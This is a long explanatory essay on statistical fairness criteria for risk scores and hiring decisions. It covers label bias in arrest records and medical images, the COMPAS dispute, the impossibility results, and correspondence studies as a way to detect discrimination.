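The tool violates equalized odds and sufficiency in World 5, to the disadvantage of group 0, but satisfies both in World 6. An auditor who has only the arrest records will calculate the World 5 figures in either case.

Acting on those figures can do harm. The court could satisfy equalized odds on the records by changing nothing for group 0 and flagging people in group 1 by lottery, 92.5 percent of the younger people and 17.5 percent of the older ones. Group 1's true positive rate stays at 70 percent, and its false positive rate rises to 195/600, or 32.5 percent. In World 5 this equalizes the error rates, but only by raising group 1's false positive rate. In World 6 the error rates were already equal, and after the change the court wrongly flags 195 people in group 1 and 120 in group 0.

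Even if we knew how many offenses were missing, we could not determine the error rates, because police may not miss people at random. Fogliato and colleagues derived bounds for this situation. Suppose 200 members of group 0 reoffended without being caught. If the tool flagged all of them, the group's actual false positive rate is 10 percent and its true positive rate is 85 percent. If it flagged none of them, the rates are 43 percent and 35 percent.

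### Construct space and observed space

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) described this problem in general terms in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. The construct space contains the qualities we would like to base a decision on, and the observed space contains what we manage to measure. A college might care about an applicant's grit, for example, but have only the applicant's answers to a questionnaire about it. Inputs can be poor measurements, just as outcomes can. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives the example of measuring job stability by days worked in the past three years, which puts women who took maternity leave at a disadvantage.

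Nobody can inspect the construct space directly, so Friedler and colleagues argue that every claim of fairness depends on an assumption about it. They formalize two such assumptions. "What you see is what you get" means that any two people differ by nearly the same amount in the construct space and the observed space. "We're all equal" means that the groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space, regardless of the measurements. World 5 satisfies the first assumption and World 6 satisfies the second.

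Each assumption favors a different kind of rule. If the measurements are accurate, people with similar records really are similar, so treating them similarly achieves individual fairness. Even then, the guarantee requires graded decisions, because any yes-or-no cutoff separates some people who are almost identical. If the groups really are equal, Friedler and colleagues prove that giving both the same distribution of decisions, as demographic parity does, prevents discrimination between groups. Each rule can fail under the other assumption. In World 5, demographic parity ignores a real difference in risk. In World 6, treating people according to their arrest records reproduces the police's omissions.

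We cannot tell from the records which assumption is right, because Worlds 5 and 6 have the same records. Sometimes better records would not help either. Friedler and colleagues point out that "we're all equal" can also be a moral position, which holds that a decision should treat the groups as equal even though they differ, because they differ for reasons outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. Someone who holds this view could accept every fact about World 5 and still want demographic parity. The choice of construct raises the same issue. A college that wants to reward diligence has to decide whether it means the diligence applicants have when they apply or the diligence they would have shown with a better start in life.

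### Which tests let a disparity grow

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, used the two assumptions to compare the standard criteria. In their definition, a yes-or-no decision amplifies a disparity if the gap between the groups' decision rates is larger than the gap in the construct:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)| > |P(Y* = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y* = 1 | A = 1)|

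They consider an assumption a good reason to adopt a test if, under that assumption, the test prevents amplification and a perfect predictor of Y* would pass it. Their results are as follows, for cases in which only one of the assumptions is true:

| Test | Records are accurate | Groups are equal underneath |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | No amplification, but a perfect predictor fails | No amplification, and a perfect predictor passes |
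| Equalized odds | No amplification, and a perfect predictor passes | Amplification possible |
| Predictive parity (sufficiency applied to decisions) | Amplification possible | Amplification possible |
| Calibration | Amplification possible once a cutoff turns scores into decisions | Amplification possible |

The result for equalized odds takes one line to prove when everything is yes or no. If both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), then

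gap in decisions = |TPR − FPR| × gap in recorded outcomes,

and |TPR − FPR| cannot exceed 1. The court's lottery shows why the records have to be accurate. It flags 47.5 percent of group 1 and 40 percent of group 0, a gap of 7.5 points, which equals (0.70 − 0.325) × 20. In World 5 the groups' reoffending rates differ by 20 points, so the lottery amplifies nothing. In World 6 they don't differ at all, so the entire 7.5 points is amplification.

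Predictive parity does worse because it allows decisions that almost copy group membership. Suppose the court flags 990 people in group 1, of whom 398 are rearrested, and only 10 in group 0, of whom 4 are rearrested. In each group, about 40 percent of the flagged people and 20 percent of the others are then rearrested, so the decisions nearly satisfy predictive parity, and slightly different proportions would satisfy it exactly. But the rates at which the court flags the two groups differ by 98 percentage points, far more than their rates of reoffending differ in either world.

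Demographic parity never amplifies a disparity, but it can reduce accuracy. If the true rates differ by 20 points, a decision that satisfies it can be right about at most 90 percent of people, averaged over the two groups. It also allows other kinds of unfairness, as in World 3, where equal shares of men and women saw the ad but only the men who saw it were skilled. Yeom and Tschantz recommend treating amplification as a reason to investigate further, as Hardt and colleagues do with their own criterion.

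They also doubt that either assumption is exactly true in practice, and propose a range of intermediate assumptions in which a fraction α of the recorded gap is real. For each α, the matching test allows a gap in decisions of at most α times the recorded gap. For the court, α = 0.5 would allow a gap of up to 10 points. They would leave the choice of α to social research and public debate, because the records are compatible with every value. Since α cannot exceed 1, the range excludes cases where the real difference is larger than the recorded gap.

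### Mislabeled medical images

Medical imaging has the same problem, and researchers there can study it by corrupting labels on purpose. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a patient's group can help predict a diagnosis. In a presentation disparity, the same disease looks different in different groups, perhaps because doctors refer one group for scans later. In a prevalence disparity, the disease is more common in one group. In an annotation disparity, the groups' images are labeled by different standards. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives an example of annotation disparity in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports less reliably in some languages than in others.

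World 5 has a prevalence disparity and World 6 has an annotation disparity. Jones and Glocker conclude from this kind of ambiguity that every method of measuring or reducing bias relies on causal and ethical assumptions. A prevalence disparity may be a biological fact that a diagnostic model should use, or it may result from unequal access to care. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) adds that when a disease looks different across groups, it may be harder to predict in some of them, so a gap in a model's performance alone is not good evidence of bias.

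Fair representation learning, a popular remedy, trains a neural network to discard whatever would reveal a patient's group and keep everything else. Jones and colleagues proved that this method cannot be both effective and harmless if the training and test data have the same distribution. They call it effective if it removes group information that an ordinary model would have used, and harmless if it loses nothing that helps to predict the test labels. They assume that an ordinary model, with enough data, uses group information only if it helps to predict the training labels. The method can therefore be effective only if group information is useful in the training data. If the test data have the same distribution, the information is useful there too, so removing it is not harmless.

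Most evaluations split one dataset at random into training and test data, so both have the same distribution and the same pattern of labeling errors. A hospital that does this may find that removing group information lowers accuracy, but it cannot tell from this test whether the model lost medically useful information or stopped reproducing the labeling errors.

Jones and colleagues ran experiments on five datasets of chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs, in 11 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. They treated the original data as unbiased and made three biased versions. In each version they took half of the diseased patients in one group and either blurred their images, removed them from the data, or labeled them healthy. The third change is what the police do in World 6. Across 660 training runs, fair representation learning never clearly improved accuracy when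 training and test data were both unbiased. With biased training data and unbiased test data, it helped the disadvantaged group only in the blurred version, and only if the images clearly revealed the patient's group. It brought little benefit when the labels were wrong.

The more easily a classifier could identify a patient's group from the image, the better the method did relative to an ordinary model. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1) was 0.600 for the unaltered group and 0.564 for the altered one. The corruption was artificial, and Jones and colleagues doubt that it captures the complexity of real bias. They also note the practical difficulty that anyone with unbiased test data could simply train on it.

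Wrong labels also do more damage when a model can easily tell the groups apart. Jones and Glocker report an experiment in which a random 25 percent of one group's diseased patients were labeled healthy. Where the images revealed little about group membership, accuracy did not fall significantly, because the model applied what it had learned from the correctly labeled group to everyone. Where the groups were easy to tell apart, accuracy fell for the mislabeled group. The court's score would behave similarly. Using age alone, it gives young people in both groups 52.5 percent. If the court adds group membership as a feature, the fitted score is 70 percent for young people in group 1 and 35 percent for those in group 0, although young people in both groups reoffend equally often in World 6.

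### Ways to check a label

The court could distinguish its two worlds by studying the 800 members of group 0 who were not rearrested. In World 5 none of them reoffended, and in World 6 a quarter did. A confidential survey might reveal how many reoffended, if people answer honestly.

In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) compared arrests with a second measurement, police reports of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Police made an arrest in 56 percent of the incidents with a white offender and 42 percent of those with a Black offender. The evidence points the other way for drug crimes. The 2020 paper on biased labels cites surveys in which white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, and reports that Black people are more than twice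 as likely to be arrested for it. An auditor therefore cannot assume which group's offenses the records understate.

The police data also show that some of the gap arises from differences between police departments. In Tennessee, the arrest rate for simple assault was 20 percentage points higher for white offenders than for Black offenders. Half of the state's incidents with a Black offender took place in Memphis, where police made arrests in only 26 percent of simple assault cases. Within Memphis, the rates for Black and white offenders were similar. An audit of how each department records and pursues cases can find patterns like this, which do not appear in statewide totals.

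This check assumes that victims report crimes equally often whatever the offender's race, that departments submit the cases they never solve, and that police arrest the right person. Fogliato and colleagues discuss how each assumption can fail. Surveys of victims include crimes that nobody reported to the police, but they rely on the victim's account of the offender and miss crimes without a direct victim. They also give totals for groups, not a corrected outcome for each person. A reliable total of 40 percent for group 0 would rule out World 5, but the tool's false positive rate could still be anywhere between 10 and 43 percent.

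Experts can relabel a sample if the original evidence still exists, as it does with X-rays. *ProbLog4Fairness* estimates the amount of bias from a small set of cases that have both biased and unbiased labels. This works only if the new labels are correct and the sample resembles the rest of the data.

Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, tried to work without correct labels. Their method compares how often, in each group, a model's confident predictions differ from the outlines that annotators drew around objects in images. They call the results proxy estimates because the model may have systematic errors of its own. If the court applied such a method to its arrest records, it would get the same result in Worlds 5 and 6, because the method uses only the records.

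When no second measurement exists, an auditor can still calculate how much hidden offending would overturn a finding. Fogliato and colleagues did this in 2020 with a risk score they had fitted to Pennsylvania sentencing data. Police had rearrested white offenders less often than Black offenders with the same score, so the score appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. That evidence of miscalibration would disappear if 6.9 percent of white reoffenders had escaped arrest and no Black reoffenders had. COMPAS, a risk score used in Florida, had appeared calibrated, but 20 hidden reoffenders could be enough to reverse that finding. The calculation assumes that police never arrest an innocent person, and it cannot show whether the hidden reoffenders exist.

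## What follows for the choice between equal opportunity, demographic parity and sufficiency?

Even if the recorded outcome is the right one, with no undetected offenses or mislabeled images distorting the table, the paired situations still limit what a criterion can establish. A short argument gives the exact limit.

A condition is necessary for fairness if every fair situation meets it, and sufficient for fairness if every situation that meets it is fair. (The criterion called sufficiency uses the word in a different, statistical sense.) A definition of fairness must be both. Consider two situations with the same joint distribution, one fair and one unfair. An observational criterion gives the same result for both. If both satisfy it, it is not sufficient for fairness, because one of them is unfair. If both violate it, it is not necessary, because one of them is fair. So no observational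 criterion is both necessary and sufficient.

A single pair of worlds with the same joint distribution can show that a criterion isn't necessary for fairness or that it doesn't guarantee fairness, but not both. The employer in World 1 hires by a course, and the employer in World 2 hires by a test with a double standard. Suppose exactly one of them is fair. Both violate demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, so none of these criteria is necessary for fairness. Both satisfy sufficiency, so sufficiency doesn't guarantee fairness. These conclusions hold whichever employer is the fair one. The example leaves open whether sufficiency is necessary for fairness and whether satisfying equal opportunity would guarantee it.

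The insurer and the lender rule out more, because each has two scores. Someone who shares the intuition that insurers should use only the driving record, and lenders only wealth, has counterexamples in both directions:

| Criterion | Fair, but violates it | Unfair, but satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity, equalized odds | The lender's R* (wealth alone) | The lender's R̃ (wealth minus a group term) |
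| Sufficiency | The insurer's R̃ (driving record alone) | The insurer's R* (record plus a group term) |
| Demographic parity | Both of the fair scores, at a cutoff of zero | World 3's job advertisement, which no skilled woman sees |

Each entry is a counterexample by itself. No combination of these criteria can serve as a definition of fairness either, because the situations have the same joint distribution and any combination depends only on that distribution. This applies to requiring equal opportunity and sufficiency together, and to any weighted index of disparities.

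In practice, people use fairness criteria without requiring them to define fairness. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, observes that auditors treat a criterion as necessary when they condemn a system for violating it, while engineers treat it as sufficient when they train a system to satisfy it and then call the result fair. By the argument above, a given criterion could be necessary or sufficient for fairness, but not both.

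### Conflicting criteria and the COMPAS dispute

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021) summarizes two better-known theorems about conflicts between criteria. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that a score can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have the same base rate (the share with a good outcome) or the score predicts perfectly. The conditions are that the score is calibrated within groups, that people with a good outcome have the same average score in each group, and that people with a bad outcome do too. In 2017, Alexandra Chouldechova proved a similar result for yes-or-no decisions.

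The version for decisions follows from Bayes' rule. In any group,

odds that a hired person is able = odds that an applicant is able × (true positive rate / false positive rate).

The odds that a hired person is able equal the odds that an applicant from the same group is able, multiplied by the ratio of the hiring rate among able applicants to the hiring rate among unable ones. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, this ratio is the same in both groups but the applicants' odds differ. The hired members of the two groups therefore cannot be equally likely to be able, unless the rule never hires an unable person or never hires an able one. In the hiring example, the odds that an applicant is able are 1.27 in group 1 and 0.61 in group 0. For the odds among the people hired to be 4 to 1 in both groups, the ratio has to be 3.1 in group 1 and 6.5 in group 0.

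Baer and colleagues reproduce a proof that equalized odds and sufficiency can both hold only if group and outcome are independent, whatever kind of outcome and score is used. The proof uses a graph of group, outcome and score, in which a line joins two variables only if they remain dependent once the third is fixed. Equalized odds removes the line between group and score, and sufficiency removes the line between group and outcome. Group is then connected to neither variable, so it is independent of outcome. The proof assumes that every combination of values has some chance of occurring, which excludes perfect prediction.

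These theorems show that two criteria conflict on a single distribution. Hardt and colleagues show that every statistical criterion gives the same verdict on two situations with the same joint distribution. An auditor who settles on one criterion avoids the conflict but still cannot tell the two situations apart. The same is true when base rates are equal. Men and women were equally skilled in Worlds 3 and 4, and the two worlds still had matching records.

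The conflict became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score that courts in Broward County, Florida, and elsewhere use. It rates defendants from 1 to 10, based partly on a questionnaire about topics such as earlier arrests, work, housing and drug use. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have been labeled high-risk, and that white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to have been labeled low-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups. Anthony Flores and colleagues added that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

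If we treat not reoffending as the good outcome, ProPublica's first complaint is that the score violates equal opportunity, and Flores's defense is that it satisfies sufficiency. Both sides could be right about the figures. Police rearrested a larger share of the county's Black defendants, so an imperfect score that satisfied one side's criterion had to violate the other's.

Both sides also argued from observed data. ProPublica's team had scores, criminal histories, race and later offenses for 11,575 defendants but, as Baer and colleagues point out, had neither the formula nor the exact inputs. Even if everyone had agreed on a criterion, it would have given the same result for a tool that weighed only past conduct and for one that held the groups to different standards, if both produced the same joint distribution. Hedden notes that the questionnaire does not ask about race. That is relevant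 to which kind of tool this was, and it comes from the questionnaire, not the error rates.

Whether COMPAS satisfies sufficiency also depends on which groups the auditor compares. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60 percent of the time. The score therefore violates sufficiency for sex, though it roughly satisfies it for race. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women to correct this kind of error, which means using a protected attribute to satisfy a fairness criterion.

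### Enforcing equal opportunity on the two employers

A criterion can be useful without defining fairness if enforcing it improves matters. In the hiring example, whether it does depends on which situation produced the data. Equal opportunity requires the employer to close the gap between the true positive rates, which are 85.7 percent in group 1 and 63.2 percent in group 0.

In World 2, the employer can remove the double standard by hiring members of group 0 who have middle grades, as it already does in group 1. It then hires about 326 able and 169 unable members of group 0. Both error rates match across the groups, so the employer also satisfies equalized odds.

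World 1 has no middle grades, so the employer knows only that the 700 refused members of group 0 lack the course. One in five of them is able. To hire another 86 able people, the employer has to hire 61 percent of the 700 by lottery, which also brings in 343 unable people.

| Result for group 0 | True positive rate | False positive rate | Able among the hired | Right decisions, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
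| Before, in either world | 63.2% | 9.7% | 80% | 80% |
| World 2, middle grades hired | 85.7% | 27.3% | 66% | 78.8% |
| World 1, lottery | 85.7% | 65.0% | 45% | 67.1% |

Group 1's false positive rate stays at 27.3 percent, so the lottery satisfies equal opportunity but more than doubles the gap in false positive rates and reverses its direction. Sufficiency held before but fails after either change.

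An employer who wanted to lose as little accuracy as possible would turn away 26 percent of group 1's course finishers at random instead of holding that lottery, because equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, not high ones. Both rates would then be 63.2 percent, and 75.3 percent of decisions would be right. In what philosophers call leveling down, about 126 able members of group 1 would lose a job and nobody in group 0 would gain one.

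Hardt and colleagues' procedure for correcting yes-or-no decisions would recommend this if both kinds of mistake were equally bad. It chooses a probability of acceptance for each of the four combinations of group and original decision, using only the joint distribution. That distribution is the same in both worlds, so the recommendation is too. The World 2 employer would also turn away, by lottery, a quarter of the group 1 applicants it would otherwise hire, although hiring by grade would satisfy the same criterion with 78.8 percent of decisions right. Somebody has to know that the grades exist to find this better remedy. Hardt and colleagues advise decision makers to use the procedure only when they can no longer invest in better features and more data.

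### Who pays for uncertainty

That advice reflects their main argument for equal opportunity. A lender who maximizes profit has little reason to study a small group that its score predicts badly, so it refuses most of the group, including reliable borrowers. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to accept the same share of reliable borrowers from every group, so it must lend more freely where it predicts badly, and it loses money on the defaults. Hardt and colleagues describe this as moving the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision maker, who, unlike the group, can pay for better predictions.

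They used their 301,536 credit scores to estimate how much profit a lender would lose under each rule. They assumed that a loan is profitable if the applicant has at least an 82 percent chance of not defaulting on any account, which matches a common cutoff score of 620, so lending to a defaulter costs about 4.6 times as much as refusing a reliable borrower. They compared each rule with the most profitable one, which sets a separate cutoff for each race at the score where 82 percent of that group's borrowers do not default.

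| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cutoff for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity cost the lender less than a quarter as much as demographic parity. Equalized odds cost more than twice as much as equal opportunity because it also requires the lender to classify every group as inaccurately as the group the score predicts worst, so the lender can't use the score's greater accuracy for white applicants. Demographic parity reversed the original disparity, so that Black applicants who would not default qualified more easily than their counterparts in other groups.

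These percentages measure only the lender's profit under one assumed cost of default, not the effects of a default on the borrower. The hiring example also complicates the claim about who bears the burden. If the World 1 employer levels down, it loses some accuracy, which gives it a reason to look for a better test, but the 126 able applicants it turns away lose more.

Hardt and colleagues headed one of their conclusions "Measuring unfairness, rather than proving fairness". They did not present their criterion as a definition of fairness, which is consistent with their theorem that such criteria cannot distinguish situations with the same joint distribution.

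### Error rates and the distribution of risk

The best-developed statistical objection is that error rates depend on more than how a decision maker treats people. In World 1, the employer applies the same rule to everyone, but the true positive rates differ by more than 22 points, only because twice as many members of group 1 finished the course.

Comparing applicants near the cutoff would show whether the employer holds both groups to the same standard. An error rate averages over everybody, including people far from the cutoff whose treatment was never in doubt. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that differences in error rates therefore often reflect how risk is distributed in each group more than the quality of the decisions.

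They give a hypothetical example in which a group's false positive rate improves while its situation gets worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 800 Black defendants would not reoffend and a court detains 200 of them, a false positive rate of 25 percent. Police then start arresting Black residents for minor drug offenses, which adds 200 defendants. The court releases all of them, and none reoffends. The false positive rate falls to 200 out of 1,000, or 20 percent, although the court has changed nothing and police have arrested more Black residents.

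In the Broward County data, police later rearrested 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants for violent offenses. If society's best cutoff for detention were a 25 percent risk, equal false positive rates would require a cutoff of about 31 percent for Black defendants and 17 percent for white defendants. (The 2018 paper swaps these two cutoffs, which contradicts its conclusion that white defendants would face the stricter rule.) Courts would then detain white defendants who pose little risk and release Black defendants who pose more. Since victims often know their attackers, Corbett-Davies and Goel expect Black communities to suffer much of the harm from those releases.

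They also dispute the argument from incentives. Their predictions were about equally informative for both groups: a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 76 percent of the time among Black defendants and 75 percent among white defendants. The gap in false positive rates was therefore not a sign of neglected data. A designer could close the gap by making the predictions for Black defendants worse. Blurring the differences between low-risk and high-risk defendants moved their estimated risks toward the average, which was below the cutoff. The false positive rates became equal when the figure for Black defendants had fallen from 76 to 57 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. This is an objection to rules that equalize a single error rate. Equalized odds is harder to satisfy this way because it also equalizes the rate of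 missed reoffenders, which the blurring raises.

Their alternative is to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one cutoff to everyone. The rationale is clear when mistakes are about equally bad for everyone. But the employers in Worlds 1 and 2 both do this already, as do the insurer and the lender when they use R*, so this approach doesn't help anyone who thinks these cases differ.

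Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that sufficiency does not guarantee fairness either. A bank could estimate risk from zip codes alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each zip code default equally often, the bank's scores satisfy sufficiency, yet it can refuse nearly all Black applicants by refusing everyone from the poorer zip codes. This resembles redlining, an illegal practice in which lenders avoided Black neighborhoods. An auditor can detect it by checking whether the bank ignored useful information, but only if the auditor has access to that information.

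In 2023, a five-author version of Corbett-Davies and Goel's paper turned the objection into a general argument for judging policies by their consequences. It gives the example of a college that imposes one of several popular fairness criteria and can end up admitting a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared than if it had pursued those two goals directly. Idaho legislators considered requiring one such criterion in a 2019 bill, which did not pass, that would have made equal error rates across groups mandatory for pretrial risk tools.

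### Features that come before the outcome

Baer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from causal graphs. As in their loan model, they assume that group membership A influences the features X, and that X influences the outcome Y, not the reverse. The score R is calculated from X. Because the features don't fully determine the outcome, two people who both repaid may have had very different incomes, and the one from the richer group probably had the higher income. A score based on income will therefore normally still depend on the group among people who repaid, which violates equalized odds.

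The best a real predictor can do is find each person's true chance of a good outcome given their features and group. Baer and colleagues call this chance the signal, written θ, and it usually violates equalized odds. This weakens one of the original arguments for equalized odds, which is that a perfect predictor satisfies it. A predictor is perfect in that sense only if it also predicts the noise, such as the accident that keeps a borrower from working.

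They therefore propose replacing Y with θ. A score satisfies parity by signal, which they also call separation by signal, if it is independent of group given θ. People with the same chance of repaying then get the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. Since nobody knows θ exactly, an auditor can use in its place a second prediction that seems more accurate than the score being audited.

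Both employers satisfy parity by signal, because each hires everyone whose chance of being able is above one half. R* satisfies it for both the insurer and the lender, and R̃ violates it for both, because R̃ gives different scores to people with the same chance of a good outcome. Sufficiency gives the same results. Since θ depends only on the joint distribution of features, group and outcome, parity by signal is itself an observational criterion, and by the theorem it cannot distinguish the two cases in either pair.

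The graphs help show when equalized odds is appropriate. It works well if the features are consequences of the outcome, as in the insurer's original scenario, though Baer and colleagues consider such cases rare. But the distribution shared by the insurer and the lender doesn't determine the direction of the arrows between the features and the outcome, so an auditor must already know that direction to choose a criterion this way.

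### People, coins and rooms

Hedden offers a philosophical argument against nearly all the criteria at once. It has three premises.

1. If a perfectly fair predictor can violate a criterion, that criterion is not necessary for fairness.
2. Suppose that everyone receives a coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. A predictor that reads each label, reports it as the score, and predicts heads whenever the label is above one half is perfectly fair to the people in both rooms.
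3. This predictor can violate ten of the eleven statistical criteria in the literature.

Those ten criteria are therefore not necessary for fairness. The exception is calibration within groups, which always holds here, apart from chance variation, because the label is the true probability.

For the third premise, Hedden puts 20 people in each room. Room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. Room B has 10 with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly the labeled rates, half the people in each room get heads.

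| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |
| True positive rate | 9/10 = 90% | 6/10 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Heads among those predicted heads | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |

Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds all fail, although the base rates are equal. Room A's coins are simply easier to predict.

This argument requires only one fair case, while Hardt and colleagues' theorem requires a fair and an unfair case with the same distribution. The argument also concerns only whether a criterion is necessary for fairness, so a lender could accept it and still believe that satisfying equal opportunity guarantees fairness.

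The first premise is true by definition, so critics have to reject one of the others or deny that the case matters. One could object to the third premise that if people were randomly assigned to large rooms, the rooms would be nearly identical and the violations would disappear. But violations can still occur in rooms of 20, and the predictor treats nobody unfairly when they do. Hedden concedes that rooms differ from races, which have a history of oppression and influence people's features, but replies that one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a criterion is necessary for fairness.

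In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) accept Hedden's argument for coins but deny that it extends to ordinary predictions about people. Tossing a coin a thousand times reveals its bias, but a court cannot release the same defendant a thousand times, so it estimates the risk from other people who resemble the defendant. They hold that predictions from other people's data put at risk the right to be treated as an individual, though other considerations can outweigh that right. Such predictions may therefore have to satisfy conditions that coin labels don't, possibly including equalized odds. This argument shows that Hedden's case leaves room for such conditions, but it doesn't show that equalized odds is one of them, because equal error rates do not make a prediction about a defendant any more individual.

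Fleisher replies that the case is easy to modify. Suppose the coins come from factory runs, every coin in a run has the same bias, and the labels come from tossing other coins in the run. Society has decided to allot some scarce goods by lottery and uses the coins to do it. The labels now rest on data about other members of a class, and the predictor still seems fair. But those other members are coins, and Viganò and colleagues had said that the distinction matters morally only for people. A closer counterexample would need labels inferred from other people's conduct.

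Other critics object to sufficiency. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that violating calibration between groups is unfair in some cases and not in others, so examples on either side do not generalize. Fleisher gives a case in which the violation seems harmless. A city must decide which houses need lead paint removed. Missing a house could poison a child, and the work is cheap by comparison, so the city gives every house the maximum score of 10. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so a score of 10 corresponds to a higher risk for them than for white homeowners. This violates sufficiency, but the city treats every house and nobody has a reasonable complaint.

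The philosopher Benjamin Eva has proposed a different necessary condition for fairness, which Fleisher calls base rate tracking. It requires the gap between the groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates. The lead paint case violates this condition because the average scores are equal and the base rates are not. Both employers in the hiring example satisfy it. If being hired counts as a score of 0.8 and being refused as 0.2, the average scores are 0.56 and 0.38, which equal the groups' shares of able applicants. Like sufficiency, base rate tracking could be necessary only if the lead paint case is unfair, and it cannot distinguish the two employers.

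Hedden's defense of calibration conflicts with the intuition that the insurer should use the driving record alone. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that those in room A land heads 10 percent of the time and those in room B 30 percent. A calibrated score then has to use the room. Hedden would accept this and give up the requirement to ignore group membership. Someone who shares the intuition about the insurer will give up calibration instead.

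A more radical response is to stop looking for fairness in the algorithm. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people, and that one has to examine the organization and politics around it. Hedden also accepts that a fair predictor can do harm when a court or lender uses it badly, and suggests that the remedy may be to change the decisions or social policy.

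### Criteria as evidence

Fleisher's conclusion fits the logic best. Counterexamples show that no criterion is necessary or sufficient for fairness, but a violation can still be evidence of unfairness. The strength of that evidence depends on what else the auditor knows.

In the hiring example, suppose an auditor considers three kinds of employer equally likely: one who hires by the course, one who uses the test with a double standard, and one who uses the test with the same cutoff for both groups. The records show that equal opportunity fails. This rules out the third employer, because grades depend only on ability and a common cutoff would give equal rates. The other two remain equally likely, since both would have produced exactly these numbers, so the probability of a double standard rises from one third to one half. If the auditor already knew that the employer gives no test, the probability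 of a double standard on the test would stay at zero despite the same violation.

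## What further evidence can tell the situations apart?

An auditor who cannot tell World 1 from World 2 using the records can do so with an experiment. Suppose the employer refused an applicant from group 0 with a middle grade on the test. The auditor changes the group on the application from 0 to 1 and resubmits it with nothing else changed. In World 2, the employer now hires the applicant. World 1 has no grades, so the auditor makes the same change to the application of someone who lacks the course. The employer refuses both versions because its rule depends only on the course.

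The auditor doesn't need to know in advance which applicants to pick. Switching the group reverses the decision for about 400 of the 2,000 applicants in World 2 and for none in World 1. If the auditor resubmits 20 randomly chosen applications with the group switched, the chance that the World 2 employer makes the same decision as before on all 20 is about 1 percent. But an auditor who resubmitted only applications with high or low grades would never find a difference.

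The joint distribution doesn't contain this result, because it covers only the employer's decisions on applications as they arrived. Changing the group on the form is an intervention. Worlds 1 and 2 have the same P(A, Y, Ŷ) but differ in P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 1)), where A is the group on the form. If the auditor switched every member of group 0 to group 1, the World 2 employer would hire about 495 of them instead of 300, while the World 1 employer would still hire 300.

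Switching the group marker also distinguishes the insurer from the lender. Changing it from −1 to 1 raises the insurer's R* by 2 if the driving record stays fixed, but leaves the lender's R* unchanged if wealth stays fixed. The same switch lowers the lender's R̃ by 2 and leaves the insurer's R̃ unchanged.

The experiment cannot tell Worlds 3 and 4 apart, where the system shows a job ad to everyone with X1 = 1. Switching the recorded sex while keeping X1 does not change the decision, because sex affects it only through how X1 arises. The experiment also cannot tell Worlds 5 and 6 apart, where the court's score uses only age.

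### Fictitious applicants

A recruiter would notice the same application arriving twice under different names, so researchers send out fictitious applications with randomly assigned names and compare the average responses. This design is called a correspondence study.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. They sampled up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and aimed to send four pairs of applications to each job. Each pair had one application with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. They assigned work history, schooling and other details at random, so the two sets of résumés were about equally good on average.

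Within 30 days, employers tried to contact 25.1 percent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names. The gap of 2.1 percentage points is about 9 percent of the Black contact rate. The gap varied widely between companies, and the fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should be wrong about roughly one of them.

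Men and women had nearly equal contact rates overall, but some companies favored men and others favored women, which an auditor who pooled all the companies would have missed. The standard deviation of the gap across companies was 2.7 points for sex and 1.9 points for race.

The experiment shows that the names affected employers' responses, which no table of real applicants could show without further assumptions. It doesn't show which policy or person was responsible. The gaps varied little among the vendors that run companies' hiring websites, so Kline and colleagues doubt that screening software explains the differences between companies. They also warn that such a study can miss bias at later stages of hiring, or against applicants with qualifications it didn't include. An auditor in World 2 who sent only applications with high and low grades would miss the bias for the second reason.

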